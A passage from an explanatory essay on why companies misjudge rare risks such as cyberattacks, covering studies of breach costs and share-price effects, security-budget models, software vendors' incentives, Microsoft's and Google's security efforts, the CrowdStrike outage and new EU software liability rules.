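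The study is strong evidence that most of these managers did not foresee a general fall in house prices. It is weaker evidence about what they expected of the risky loans at the centre of the crisis, because they were not the kind of people who took out such loans. A manager could have expected many poor borrowers to default and still believed that overall prices would not fall. Cheng and colleagues also could not observe whether any managers had bet against housing in other ways, though they note that doing so was difficult and costly.

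They acknowledge that even a person who used all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. Still, the managers' heavy buying suggests that some were unusually optimistic about the market their careers depended on. Bad incentives may have contributed to this optimism, because it is easier to believe in a product when selling it pays well. If so, correcting the incentives might also make managers' beliefs more accurate.

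### Warnings that never reach the top

Sometimes an employee judges a risk correctly but the people who set the budget never hear about it. The company has still misjudged the risk, because a company's belief is the estimate its decision-makers use. If a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each layer has a 70% chance of passing it on, the warning has a 24% chance of reaching the top.

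Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied faults during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), he found that staff were more likely to report near misses when NASA emphasised safety over other goals and when it emphasised the project's importance.

This makes the number of reports a misleading guide to danger. A fall from 100 reported near misses to 50 could mean that half as many occurred, or that staff had become half as likely to report them. Managers who neglect safety may therefore see encouraging figures while the risk is growing.

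Passing on every warning would not solve the problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies whose engineers wrote warning memos, only ten had a failure that year. Executives who received every such memo would soon struggle to pick out the serious ones. They need someone who knows the system better than they do to check and rank the warnings.

### Evidence that companies do see some risks coming

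Companies sometimes judge the danger correctly. DuPont's insiders expected a large legal penalty if anyone discovered the company's pollution. Annual reports, in which American public companies must describe their main business risks, also provide evidence. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) measured how closely each company's description of its cyber risks resembled those that other companies had written before hackers attacked them. Companies with a closer resemblance were more likely to suffer an attack later.

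So these descriptions are more than standard legal wording, and at least some of the people who write them know something about their company's exposure. Investors may know about that exposure too. Shares in the high-scoring companies earned up to 8.3% a year more than other shares, as they would if investors wanted a higher return for holding them. The same shares did badly when cyber risk was high.

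This shows that companies' reports can help rank them by risk, which is easier than estimating the risk correctly. Suppose three companies have yearly chances of attack of 2%, 4% and 8%, but their managers estimate 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Readers could use the reports to rank the companies correctly, even though each company underestimated its risk by a factor of four and might therefore spend too little on security.

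Researchers also produced the score by comparing thousands of reports, which a company's own managers may never have done. A retailer that describes its huge database of customer records reveals a risk, even if its managers haven't thought about how likely a theft is. The wording of reports can also follow the news, as it did after hurricanes. Companies' reactions to cyberattacks against them are another test of what they believed, and suggest that many had underestimated the risk.

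### Does experience help?

The hurricane study suggests that managers give a rare risk too little attention in quiet times and too much after a nearby disaster. For the rarest failures, quiet times last much longer. If a company sees a nearby disaster once every twenty years and stays alert for two years afterwards, it will neglect the risk 90% of the time. A brief scare may be enough to get a sea wall built, and the wall will still be there after people stop worrying. A scare is less useful for maintenance or staff training, which managers have to fund every year.

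Companies get better at judging some risks with practice. Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) found in *Failing to Learn?* that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. A failed launch usually gives engineers something specific to fix, and the new design remains after the shock fades. By contrast, managers who only watch a hurricane pass by may have nothing to change except how much cash they hold.

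If companies learn best from failures, an industry's age matters less than how many failures its companies have been able to study. If each company has a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure, an industry of 200 companies can expect about two failures a year, while an industry of five can expect one every twenty years. The securitisation managers worked in an established business with plenty of data, but they had little experience of house prices falling nationwide.

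Older industries may have other advantages. Dessaint and Matray found that large companies reacted less to nearby hurricanes, partly because they made more decisions collectively, judging by how often their filings mentioned committees. These companies also depended less on local markets and could borrow more easily. But a weaker reaction to a recent disaster does not prove better judgement overall. Dessaint and Matray could not tell whether the companies that stopped reacting after several hurricanes had learned to prepare in quiet times or had just become used to hurricanes.

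A young industry has few failures to learn from, and Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues that start-ups backed by venture capital are also prone to overconfidence. He adds that they face the winner's curse, in which the people who go ahead with a venture tend to be those who overestimated its prospects. Suppose the true chance that a new product will cause a disaster is 1%, and five companies estimate it at 0.3%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.8%. Their estimates are right on average, but if a company launches only when its estimate is below 0.5%, the only one to launch will be the company that estimated 0.3%, less than a third of the true risk.

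## What do security failures cost the companies that suffer them?

Data breaches and other cyberattacks have hit thousands of companies, so managers have had far more failures to learn from than managers in a young industry. Researchers also have good records, because every American state now requires companies to notify people whose personal information is stolen.

The best-known estimate comes from Romanosky, who studied about 12,000 incidents in a database that Advisen compiled for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), the typical incident cost the affected company about $200,000, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Romanosky counted the costs of investigating the incident, notifying and helping customers, and dealing with legal action. He compared the total with an estimate that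 businesses lose 5% of their revenue to fraud.

Romanosky suggested that companies might already be "doing the right thing". Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded from the same figures that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. Both could be right, because Romanosky measured what companies themselves lose. A company could be spending the right amount for its shareholders but too little for everyone else.

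A safeguard can be worth buying even if the loss it reduces is small relative to revenue. If a company with $1 billion in revenue expects to lose $4 million a year, or 0.4% of its revenue, it should pay $1 million to halve that loss.

The typical incident is also a poor guide to the expected loss. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) gives Romanosky's median cost as $170,000 and his average as $6 million, because a few incidents were very expensive. At the average cost, a company with a 5% yearly chance of an incident would expect to lose $300,000 a year. A manager who used the median cost instead would estimate $8,500, about 35 times less.

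### How the costs have changed

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a newer version of the same database. For incidents between 2015 and 2024, it puts the median loss at $603,000 and the average at $14 million, in 2024 dollars. Larger companies lose more, especially in the worst incidents.

| Company's annual revenue | Median loss | Loss that one incident in twenty exceeds |
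|---|---|---|
| Less than $100m | $357,000 | $9.1m |
| $100m to $1bn | $467,000 | $12.3m |
| $1bn to $10bn | $1.8m | $61.8m |
| More than $10bn | $2.2m | $266.2m |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue can easily absorb even the $266 million loss. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, a $9.1 million loss is almost half a year's sales, and the company may go bankrupt before compensating anyone.

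Security incidents have become more expensive and more common. The Cyentia Institute estimates that the median loss from an incident grew from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, or from 0.08% to 0.65% of the company's revenue. Over the same period, a typical company's yearly chance of an incident rose from 2.5% to 9.3%.

The median loss from a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, grew about twentyfold to $3.2 million. But the median loss in retail fell from $6.5 million to $142,000, possibly because better payment-card security left less for thieves to take. The very largest companies became less likely to have an incident, while the risk for small ones more than doubled. Large companies' bigger security budgets might explain the difference, but the data aren't enough to confirm it.

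All these figures depend on what becomes public. Court cases and company filings tend to include direct costs, such as legal settlements, and leave out reputational damage, so the recorded losses are probably too low. But many minor incidents never become public, which could make the typical incident look more expensive than it is.

The largest incidents cost far more than a typical one. An earlier Cyentia study, described by Cybersecurity Dive, covered the 103 largest since 2015. The median loss was $47 million, and 28% of the incidents cost more than $100 million. Five companies, including Equifax, Merck and FedEx, lost more than $1 billion each.

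### Losses to suppliers, customers and patients

Three recent attacks show how much of the damage can fall outside the company. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that processes medical payments for much of the United States. In 2025, attacks disrupted the British retailer Marks and Spencer and stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

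| Attack | Losses to the company | Losses to others |
|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransom, repairs and lost business | Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies waited for payment. Some patients struggled to get prescriptions, and criminals stole medical records. |
| Marks and Spencer, 2025 | Weeks without online sales | Criminals stole customers' personal data, and some suppliers had to work with pen and paper. |
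| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Weeks without production | Suppliers lost orders, and some of their workers lost pay or jobs. |

Adding up the columns would not give the total harm. When Marks and Spencer couldn't sell clothes online, some shoppers bought them elsewhere, so part of its loss was a rival's gain. A carmaker can make up some lost production later. A delayed payment does less harm than one that never arrives, although a small medical practice may be unable to pay its staff while it waits. UnitedHealth's loans to medical providers during the delay reduced the harm but did not undo it.

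Patients are in the weakest position. Many had not chosen Change Healthcare or even heard of it, so they couldn't have rejected it for poor security or punished it afterwards by leaving. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers did do business with the company, but a small parts maker has little power to inspect a large customer's computer systems. The British government guaranteed a loan to Jaguar Land Rover to protect the supply chain. If other manufacturers expect similar help, they'll have less reason to prepare.

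*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, warned that companies may rationally underinvest in security because outsiders bear some of the costs of a failure. Courts may make the companies responsible pay some of these costs. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a carmaker that faces numerous class-action lawsuits on top of massive losses from production shutdowns.

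### A test of foresight

None of this evidence shows whether companies foresaw the attacks. Kamiya and colleagues designed a test for that, reasoning that an attack should change nothing if everyone already understood the risk.

In their model, a company chooses its yearly chance of being hacked, p, and pays A/p for security, where A measures how expensive security is. Halving the chance therefore doubles the cost. If a successful attack would cost the company C, it minimises

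A/p + pC,

and the best choice is p = √(A/C). Suppose A is $10,000 and an attack would cost $100 million. The company should spend $1 million a year on security and accept a 1% chance of an attack.

Now suppose hackers succeed. If the chance really was 1%, as the company believed, it was unlucky and should keep spending $1 million. But the company may learn from the attack that the loss is really $400 million, perhaps because customers leave. It should then spend $2 million, which would lower the chance to 0.5%. Or it may learn that its defences were weaker than it thought, and that spending $1 million only kept the chance down to 4%. It should then also spend $2 million, which would lower the chance to 2%.

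Customers can also learn from the attack. If they already knew how likely it was, they have no new reason to leave. The company would lose money on repairs and lawsuits, but its reputation would not change.

The researchers identified 307 successful attacks on 224 listed American companies between 2005 and 2017. They included only attacks in which outsiders broke into computer systems and obtained personal information, and left out lost laptops and staff mistakes. In an earlier version of the study, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) could measure the share-price reaction to 165 of the attacks, after removing those that coincided with other major company news.

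Over the three days around the announcement of an attack, the average abnormal stock return was −0.84%, a loss of about $495 million for a company of average size in the sample. When the attackers took financial information, such as credit card or social security numbers, the average was −1.09%. When they took only other personal information, it was −0.23%, which is small enough to be due to chance. The unadjusted three-day difference between these two groups could also be due to chance, but the gap was clearer, at 1.8 percentage points, in a comparison that adjusted for industry and year.

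Shareholders seem to lose far more than the attack directly costs. The retailer Target, for example, announced a breach in December 2013 that turned out to affect almost 70 million customers. Its market value fell by $890 million that day, and it later reported $292 million in breach-related expenses, including legal settlements. Its operating profit over the next four quarters was $1.59 billion lower than over the previous four, though the breach may not have caused the whole decline.

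Kamiya and colleagues calculated that 75 attacks cost companies a total of $104 billion in market value, and concluded that direct costs and penalties explained only about 1% of the loss. That share is much too low, because they had information on direct costs for only 21 of the attacks. In those cases, the known costs and penalties explained up to 7% of the loss.

They also included only attacks after which the share price fell, and share prices often fall by chance. The average company in the wider sample was worth $59 billion. If the attacks had no effect and each company's shares happened to rise or fall by 1.5% over the three days, picking 75 companies whose shares fell would still produce an apparent combined loss of about $66 billion. The average loss of $495 million is a better guide because it includes the companies whose shares rose.

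### What changed after the attacks

Kamiya and colleagues studied the longer-term effects by matching each of 113 companies that had lost financial information with a similar company in the same industry that had not been attacked. They compared how the two groups changed from the three years before the attack to the three years after.

Sales growth fell by about 3.2 percentage points at the attacked companies compared with the others, mainly at large companies and retailers. Credit ratings also fell, by about a third of a notch. Kamiya and colleagues found that boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor company-wide risks explicitly. Chief executives' total pay did not change noticeably, but the share paid as bonuses fell by 5 percentage points. Boards also replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which give executives less reason to take risks, because options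 gain value when the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero when it falls.

Investors also marked down other companies in the same industry, by an average of 0.37% over three days. This suggests that investors had learned something about a risk the whole industry shared, since rivals might otherwise have been expected to gain by winning the victim's customers.

These changes suggest that some people had misjudged the risk, but the evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. Falling sales suggest that customers were surprised, but any manager who knew the defences were poor would not have been. Similarly, a bonus cut may mean that the board learned something the chief executive already knew. The new oversight is the most direct evidence that the people at the top had underestimated the risk, although a risk committee does not necessarily improve security.

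Boards may also have created new committees as a visible way to satisfy regulators, customers and people suing the company. Investors who sold shares in rival companies may have expected stricter laws rather than more attacks.

The changes also don't prove that the new estimates were better than the old ones. The researchers acknowledge that people might overreact to an attack because it is easy to remember, as managers did for up to two years after nearby hurricanes. Board oversight increased more in the second year after the attack than in the year of the attack, which looks more like a lasting change of mind. But a committee is harder to undo than a cash reserve, so it might remain even after the fear that led to it has faded.

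### Studies that find smaller effects

Maréchal and colleagues examined news reports of cyber incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, almost the same as in the earlier study. By the usual calculation, this result would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but they could no longer rule out chance after correcting for two problems. The usual calculation treats each company's return as separate evidence, although companies that suffer attacks are often similar and their shares tend to move together. It also doesn't account for the increase in volatility that an incident can cause.

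The best estimate is still a loss of nearly 1%, so this doesn't show that the true effect is zero. Some incidents reduced share values by more, with average losses of 1.3% for data breaches and 5.2% for incidents at health companies. Ransomware had no detectable effect on share prices, even though its direct costs have grown so much.

The studies that Maréchal and colleagues review also vary in their results. One found an average loss of only 0.37% after data breaches, and another found a significant fall only on the day after the announcement. A third found that breached companies' shares had done 3.5% worse after a year, but other events could also have affected the shares in that time. A 2003 study found a clear loss only when someone gained access to confidential information. That fits the later results and suggests that investors respond mainly when a breach gives customers a reason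 to leave or sue.

A breach that exposes sensitive data probably costs a large company's shareholders about 1% of the company's value, and sometimes much more. This gives companies a real incentive to be careful, but the figure doesn't include the losses of the people whose data was stolen.

### How much security is worth buying?

In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model that many researchers now use to analyze security budgets. In the model, a company's expected loss is its chance of a breach if it spends nothing extra on security, multiplied by what the breach would cost. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, for two broad classes of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the company should never spend more than about 37% of this expected loss.

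The result comes from diminishing returns. Take the case in which each extra dollar reduces the remaining chance by the same proportion, so that spending z lowers it to ve^(−kz). A larger k means that security is more effective. The company minimises

z + vLe^(−kz).

If kvL is less than 1, even the first dollar of spending saves less than a dollar, so the company should spend nothing. Otherwise, the best budget is ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kvL)/(kvL), which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%.

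Suppose the expected loss is $1 million a year for the company and $5 million for everyone, including the company. The best budget then depends on how much it costs to halve the remaining chance of a breach.

| Cost of each halving of the chance | Best budget for the company | Best budget for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | $0 | $1.79m |
| $250,000 | $370,000 | $950,000 |
| $50,000 | $190,000 | $310,000 |
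| $10,000 | $61,000 | $84,000 |

The 37% figure is therefore a maximum. A company should spend much less when security is very cheap, because a small outlay achieves a lot, or when security is so ineffective that it is hardly worth buying.

Gordon, Loeb and others later extended the model to include external costs. Society would then want the company to spend at most 37% of everyone's expected loss. In this example that limit is $1.84 million, which is more than the company's own expected loss. The company falls furthest short when security is expensive. It buys most of the protection society would want if halving the chance of a breach costs $10,000, but none if it costs $1 million.

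Mathematicians have extended the 37% rule to many other assumptions, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that it doesn't always hold. It could fail when a defence works only if it is complete. If a company needs a $600,000 system to prevent a $1 million expected loss, and half a system would be useless, it should spend the $600,000. The model also assumes that the company knows the probability and size of the loss, so a company that gets them wrong will calculate the wrong budget.

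### Does security spending work?

The model assumes that spending on security makes breaches less likely. This is hard to confirm. Companies often buy better security after an attack, and the most attractive targets tend to buy the most, so security can seem to cause attacks in the raw data.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to separate cause from effect using a mandatory official survey of Israeli businesses in 2020 and 2021, which 81% of companies answered. They studied 993 companies that knew about a government security directive issued in June 2017. They reasoned that companies that had fully implemented the directive were more vigilant and had probably adopted their precautions before the year in which the survey counted incidents. They estimated the effect of security on incidents from the differences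 in precautions associated with implementing the directive.

They looked at six basic precautions:

- a strong password policy
- regular software updates
- two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password
- tools that detect malicious software
- software that its maker still supports
- encryption

Only 37% of the companies used all six. Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting all six reduced the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for large, high-revenue companies that used cloud services and sold online.

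The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. The method also assumes that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading companies to adopt the precautions. Vigilant companies may also train their staff better or choose safer suppliers, in which case the estimate would overstate the precautions' effect. It could also understate the effect, since some companies may have implemented the directive because they had been attacked.

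Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that the precautions were worth their cost. The Israeli survey counted any attack that a company had to deal with, including failed attempts, and only about 10% of the companies that had dealt with one reported any harm. American companies with revenues between $100 million and $1 billion typically lose about $467,000 in a recorded incident. The six precautions would save a high-risk company about $177,000 a year if every incident in the survey cost that much, but about $18,000 if only one in ten did.

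Companies may be no better informed when they set their budgets. Gandal and colleagues describe earlier research in which companies often adopted a standard security framework without checking whether its precautions made a breach less likely. Researchers found that some security managers in Finland simply copied other companies. Copying is a sensible way to save effort if the other companies have measured the risk, but it can also spread a mistake through an industry.

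## Why is software sold with security flaws, and what has changed that?

Even a company that takes every recommended precaution runs software that somebody else wrote. If criminals find a flaw in it, users can do little except install a patch (a repair) once the vendor releases one. The vendor could have prevented the attack, but most of the damage happens on other people's computers.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. He expected problems wherever the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails.

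One of his examples was cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

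American banks' lower spending puzzled Anderson for years. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard as the explanation. British banks could refuse customers' claims, so they had little reason to check whether their security spending prevented fraud. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks probably differed in other ways. But American banks were safer while spending less, which suggests that security budgets are a poor measure of care.

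The need to grow quickly also gives software vendors a reason to neglect security. People want the programs that others already use, and switching is expensive, so an early leader may keep its customers for years. Anderson thought this made it rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". An operating system also needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write. Buyers who can't judge security won't pay extra for it, just as used-car buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't judge. Independent certification could help them, but under the European scheme that Anderson criticised, vendors chose and paid their own evaluators, so they could look for the most lenient one.

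### Sell first, fix later

Releasing flawed software can even be good for users. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that chooses how early to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. A vendor can write a patch once and copy it to every customer for almost nothing.

Suppose a software vendor can fix a fault before release for $2 million, mostly in delayed sales, or write a patch later for $500,000. Waiting saves it $1.5 million, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A carmaker that could also fix a fault before release for $2 million might otherwise have to recall 100,000 cars at $100 each. Waiting would cost it $10 million, so it fixes the fault before release.

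In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Users would be better off getting a useful program sooner and having the vendor repair it. When two vendors compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and then spends more on patches.

Flaws at release therefore don't prove that a vendor spent too little on quality. But leaving flaws to be fixed after release is harder to justify for security flaws than for ordinary bugs. A patch can prevent future crashes, but it can't recover data that has already been stolen. It also protects only the users who install it.

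Vendors don't always hurry to write the patch, either. In the 1990s, many ignored flaws that outsiders reported or were slow to fix them, so some researchers began publishing the details to force vendors to act. Anderson describes a 2004 workshop where Eric Rescorla argued that software had so many flaws that publishing a few would help attackers more than it improved the product. Rahul Telang replied that without publication, vendors wouldn't write patches at all.

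Later evidence mostly supported Telang. He and others found that vendors released patches sooner once a flaw was public. Andy Ozment, then Anderson's student, examined bug reports and concluded that software improves with age, as expected if repairs leave fewer flaws to find. Shahzad and colleagues calculated in 2012 that in 2008–2011 vendors had patched more than 85% of flaws before the public learned of them, up from 40% in 2005. This may be partly because researchers agreed to wait for a patch before publishing.

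### What a flaw costs the vendor

Vendors seldom compensate the victims, because software licences usually disclaim liability. They may still lose customers, which should lower their share prices. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* (Anwar, Khormali and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier event studies. One found that vendors lost an average of 0.6% of their share value when a flaw became public, which would be $300 million for a company worth $50 billion. The other found no significant loss.

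Most earlier research used incidents reported in the press, which are probably more serious than most. Anwar and colleagues instead used a US government database of 101,580 flaws. They trained a neural network to predict vendors' share prices and compared its predictions with the actual prices for up to three days after each disclosure. Vendors in some industries lost value, while those in others were unaffected.

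These results are hard to interpret because large vendors disclose flaws so often. The effects of one disclosure can overlap with those of the next, and the share price may already reflect investors' expectation of frequent flaws.

### Microsoft's two security campaigns

Microsoft has twice put security ahead of other work after serious attacks. In 2001, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. Anwar and colleagues cite estimates that Code Red did $2.75 billion of damage and Nimda did $1.5 billion. Some business customers threatened to switch to Linux, a free rival to Windows.

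In January 2002, Bill Gates told all of Microsoft's employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) described plans to stop developing new operating system software for a month and give 7,000 programmers security training. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that 8,500 engineers had stopped development to review existing Windows code, and that the campaign had cost more than $100 million in six months. The pause lasted two months, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*.

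Microsoft then began releasing its patches on a regular monthly schedule, which made them easier for customers to test and install. It also extended its new secure development process from Windows to its other products. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), an employee recalls that product teams often criticised the process at first. No law required these changes. Customer pressure led Microsoft, a dominant vendor, to make them, but only after customers had suffered large losses.

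The improvement didn't last in every part of the company. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents, described the hackers' method in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced keys manually, and it stopped doing so after a large cloud outage in 2021, before it had automated the process. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer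 accounts open government and business accounts too.

The State Department discovered the intrusion by using a detailed activity log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but still did not know when the board finished its review. Microsoft had published an explanation in September 2023 and soon realised it was probably wrong, but did not correct it until March 2024.

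The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that the company had drifted from the principles in Gates's memo. It knew the outcome when it judged Microsoft's decisions, so hindsight may have made them look worse. Its deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software. But the board found that other large cloud companies already had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, which is evidence that the safeguards were practical before the attack.

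Microsoft must have known the basic danger, since it had planned to retire the key. Its decision to stop replacing keys looks like a choice between the risk of another outage, which would have angered customers at once, and the risk of a stolen key, which might never have caused any trouble. Managers could have made that choice because they misjudged the chance of theft or because they expected customers to bear most of the harm. The board's findings don't show which explanation is right.

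Microsoft began its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. By April 2025, it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the initiative, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 22 times the engineering time of the two-month pause in 2002. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* nevertheless disputes Microsoft's description of the initiative as the largest of its kind, because this time the company didn't halt development of its main products. The board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new features a lower priority until security improved substantially.

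Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) says that phishing-resistant login protection now covers 99.97% of the company's combinations of users and devices. Microsoft has also removed 1.4 million unused applications and ended public access to more than 732,000 resources. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. This is a great deal of work, and the amount suggests that Microsoft had neglected routine maintenance for years. Microsoft reported these figures itself, and they don't measure how much less often attackers succeed.

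### Who paid for the CrowdStrike outage?

A vendor's mistake can do widespread damage even without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it. Delta Air Lines estimated its loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, whose standard contract limited its liability to roughly what the customer had paid for the service. Passengers who missed their flights had no contract with CrowdStrike.

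CrowdStrike's shareholders lost about $9 billion that day as the share price fell by 11%. That is more than Parametrix's estimate of the damage to those large companies. None of that money went to the victims, but the prospect of such a loss should make a vendor careful. The penalty was much smaller in the end, because most customers stayed and the shares recovered within a year.

CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a small group of computers first, and it adopted that practice afterwards. By Kamiya and colleagues' reasoning about cyberattacks, the change suggests that the company had underestimated the risk, but customer pressure could also explain it.

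### Safer code in Android

Google greatly improved the security of its Android phone software without waiting for a disaster or a law. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses a computer's memory, such as writing data beyond the space set aside for it. The older programming languages C and C++ allow these mistakes, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

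Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019, and left most of the old code in place. It reported that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 to fewer than 50 a year, so the lower percentage was not just the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. The old code became safer as engineers found and fixed its flaws, much as Ozment had observed, and the new code added few new ones.

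The decline is large and fits the way the languages work, although the figures are Google's own and the company made other security improvements in the same period. Google also found that engineers had to withdraw changes written in Rust much less often than changes in C++. The switch therefore saved the company money as well as protecting users, which makes Google's decision to pay for it less surprising.

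### Is there a market failure?

Some economists think self-interest leads companies to provide enough security in most cases. In *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?*, Dourado and Brito (2012) accept that poor security can harm outsiders, but argue that a company with a lot to lose may already buy all the security society would want. They compare it to a homeowner who enjoys flowers and will plant a garden even though the neighbours enjoy it for free. They also cite surveys in which the share of IT budgets going to security rose from 8.2% in 2007 to 14.0% in 2010.

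The argument holds for only some safeguards. Suppose an attack is certain to cost a company $1 million and outsiders another $10 million unless the company prevents it. The company will pay $100,000 for a safeguard that halves the risk. A second safeguard would halve the remaining risk for $800,000. It would reduce total expected losses by $2.75 million but the company's own by only $250,000, so the company won't buy it. Rising budgets don't show whether companies are buying safeguards like the second one. The surveys also covered what companies spend to protect their own systems, and a vendor's customers can't fix its code themselves.

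The payment card industry set its own security standards in 2004 without a law requiring them. Other defenders of the market cite this example, but Anderson would also have expected card companies and banks to be careful, because they pay for much of the fraud themselves.

de Cornière and Taylor (2021), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, find that the answer depends on how companies make money. In their model, hackers prefer companies with many customers and weak defences. If a company has a share n of the customers and fixes a share σ of its flaws, its chance of suffering a successful attack is

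h(1 − σ)²n,

where h measures how much a hacker gains per customer. The term (1 − σ) appears twice because better security both discourages hackers from trying and makes each attempt less likely to succeed. A company that reduces its unfixed flaws from 40% to 20% therefore cuts its risk by three-quarters. A company that doubles its customers doubles its risk.

That last effect makes price cuts less attractive, because a company that gains customers by lowering its price becomes a bigger target and loses some buyers who understand the danger. If both companies improve their security, size matters less and they compete harder on price. To avoid this, both spend too little on security. They also compete for buyers who ignore security.

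A company funded by advertising doesn't charge its users, so it can't attract them by cutting its price. It can use security to attract informed users from its rival, and it may spend more on security than the benefit to society justifies, because part of its gain is the rival's loss.

| | Customers pay for the product | Advertising pays for the product |
|---|---|---|
| **One company** | The right amount of security, if enough buyers understand the risk | Too little |
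| **Two competing companies** | Too little | Too much if there are many informed users or advertising is very profitable, otherwise too little |

The best fine for a breach also depends on how companies make money. It is larger than the customers' losses when competing companies charge for their products, but not when advertising funds the products. In the first case, certification may do harm by making more buyers aware of security and so changing how companies compete.

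Google earns most of its money from advertising, so Android fits the model, but a single case is weak support. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition led vendors to patch faster, but De Cornière and Taylor cite a 2019 study by Jo that found the opposite. De Cornière and Taylor's model includes only harm to companies and their customers. Adding harm to other people would strengthen the case that companies spend too little on security and make overspending less likely.

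### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union now regulates software security through its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and supply security updates, generally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

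A revised Product Liability Directive adds a right to compensation. It treats software like any other product, for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. People can claim for injury, damage to their property, and destroyed or corrupted personal data. Businesses can't claim for lost sales, so the directive would not help an airline recover its losses from an outage like CrowdStrike's.

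There is an economic argument for combining security standards with liability. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, models a vendor that can prevent attacks in advance or look for flaws later and tell its customers about them. Expert customers can then protect themselves, but this takes time and money. Even a vendor that pays for all the damage ignores this burden, so it spends too little on preventing attacks and too much on finding flaws afterwards. Lam shows that a minimum security standard combined with liability for only part of the damage can correct both errors.

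The European rules resemble this combination, since the act sets standards and the directive leaves many losses uncompensated. Lawmakers may not have found the right standard or share of liability, however. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* (2011) finds that how well liability works depends on how much losses vary between customers. In that model, patches help regardless of this variation if they are cheap to write or install.

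### Old flaws that AI models found

In 2026, AI models began finding serious flaws that people had missed for decades. Anthropic reported in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a free video program that many other products use. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

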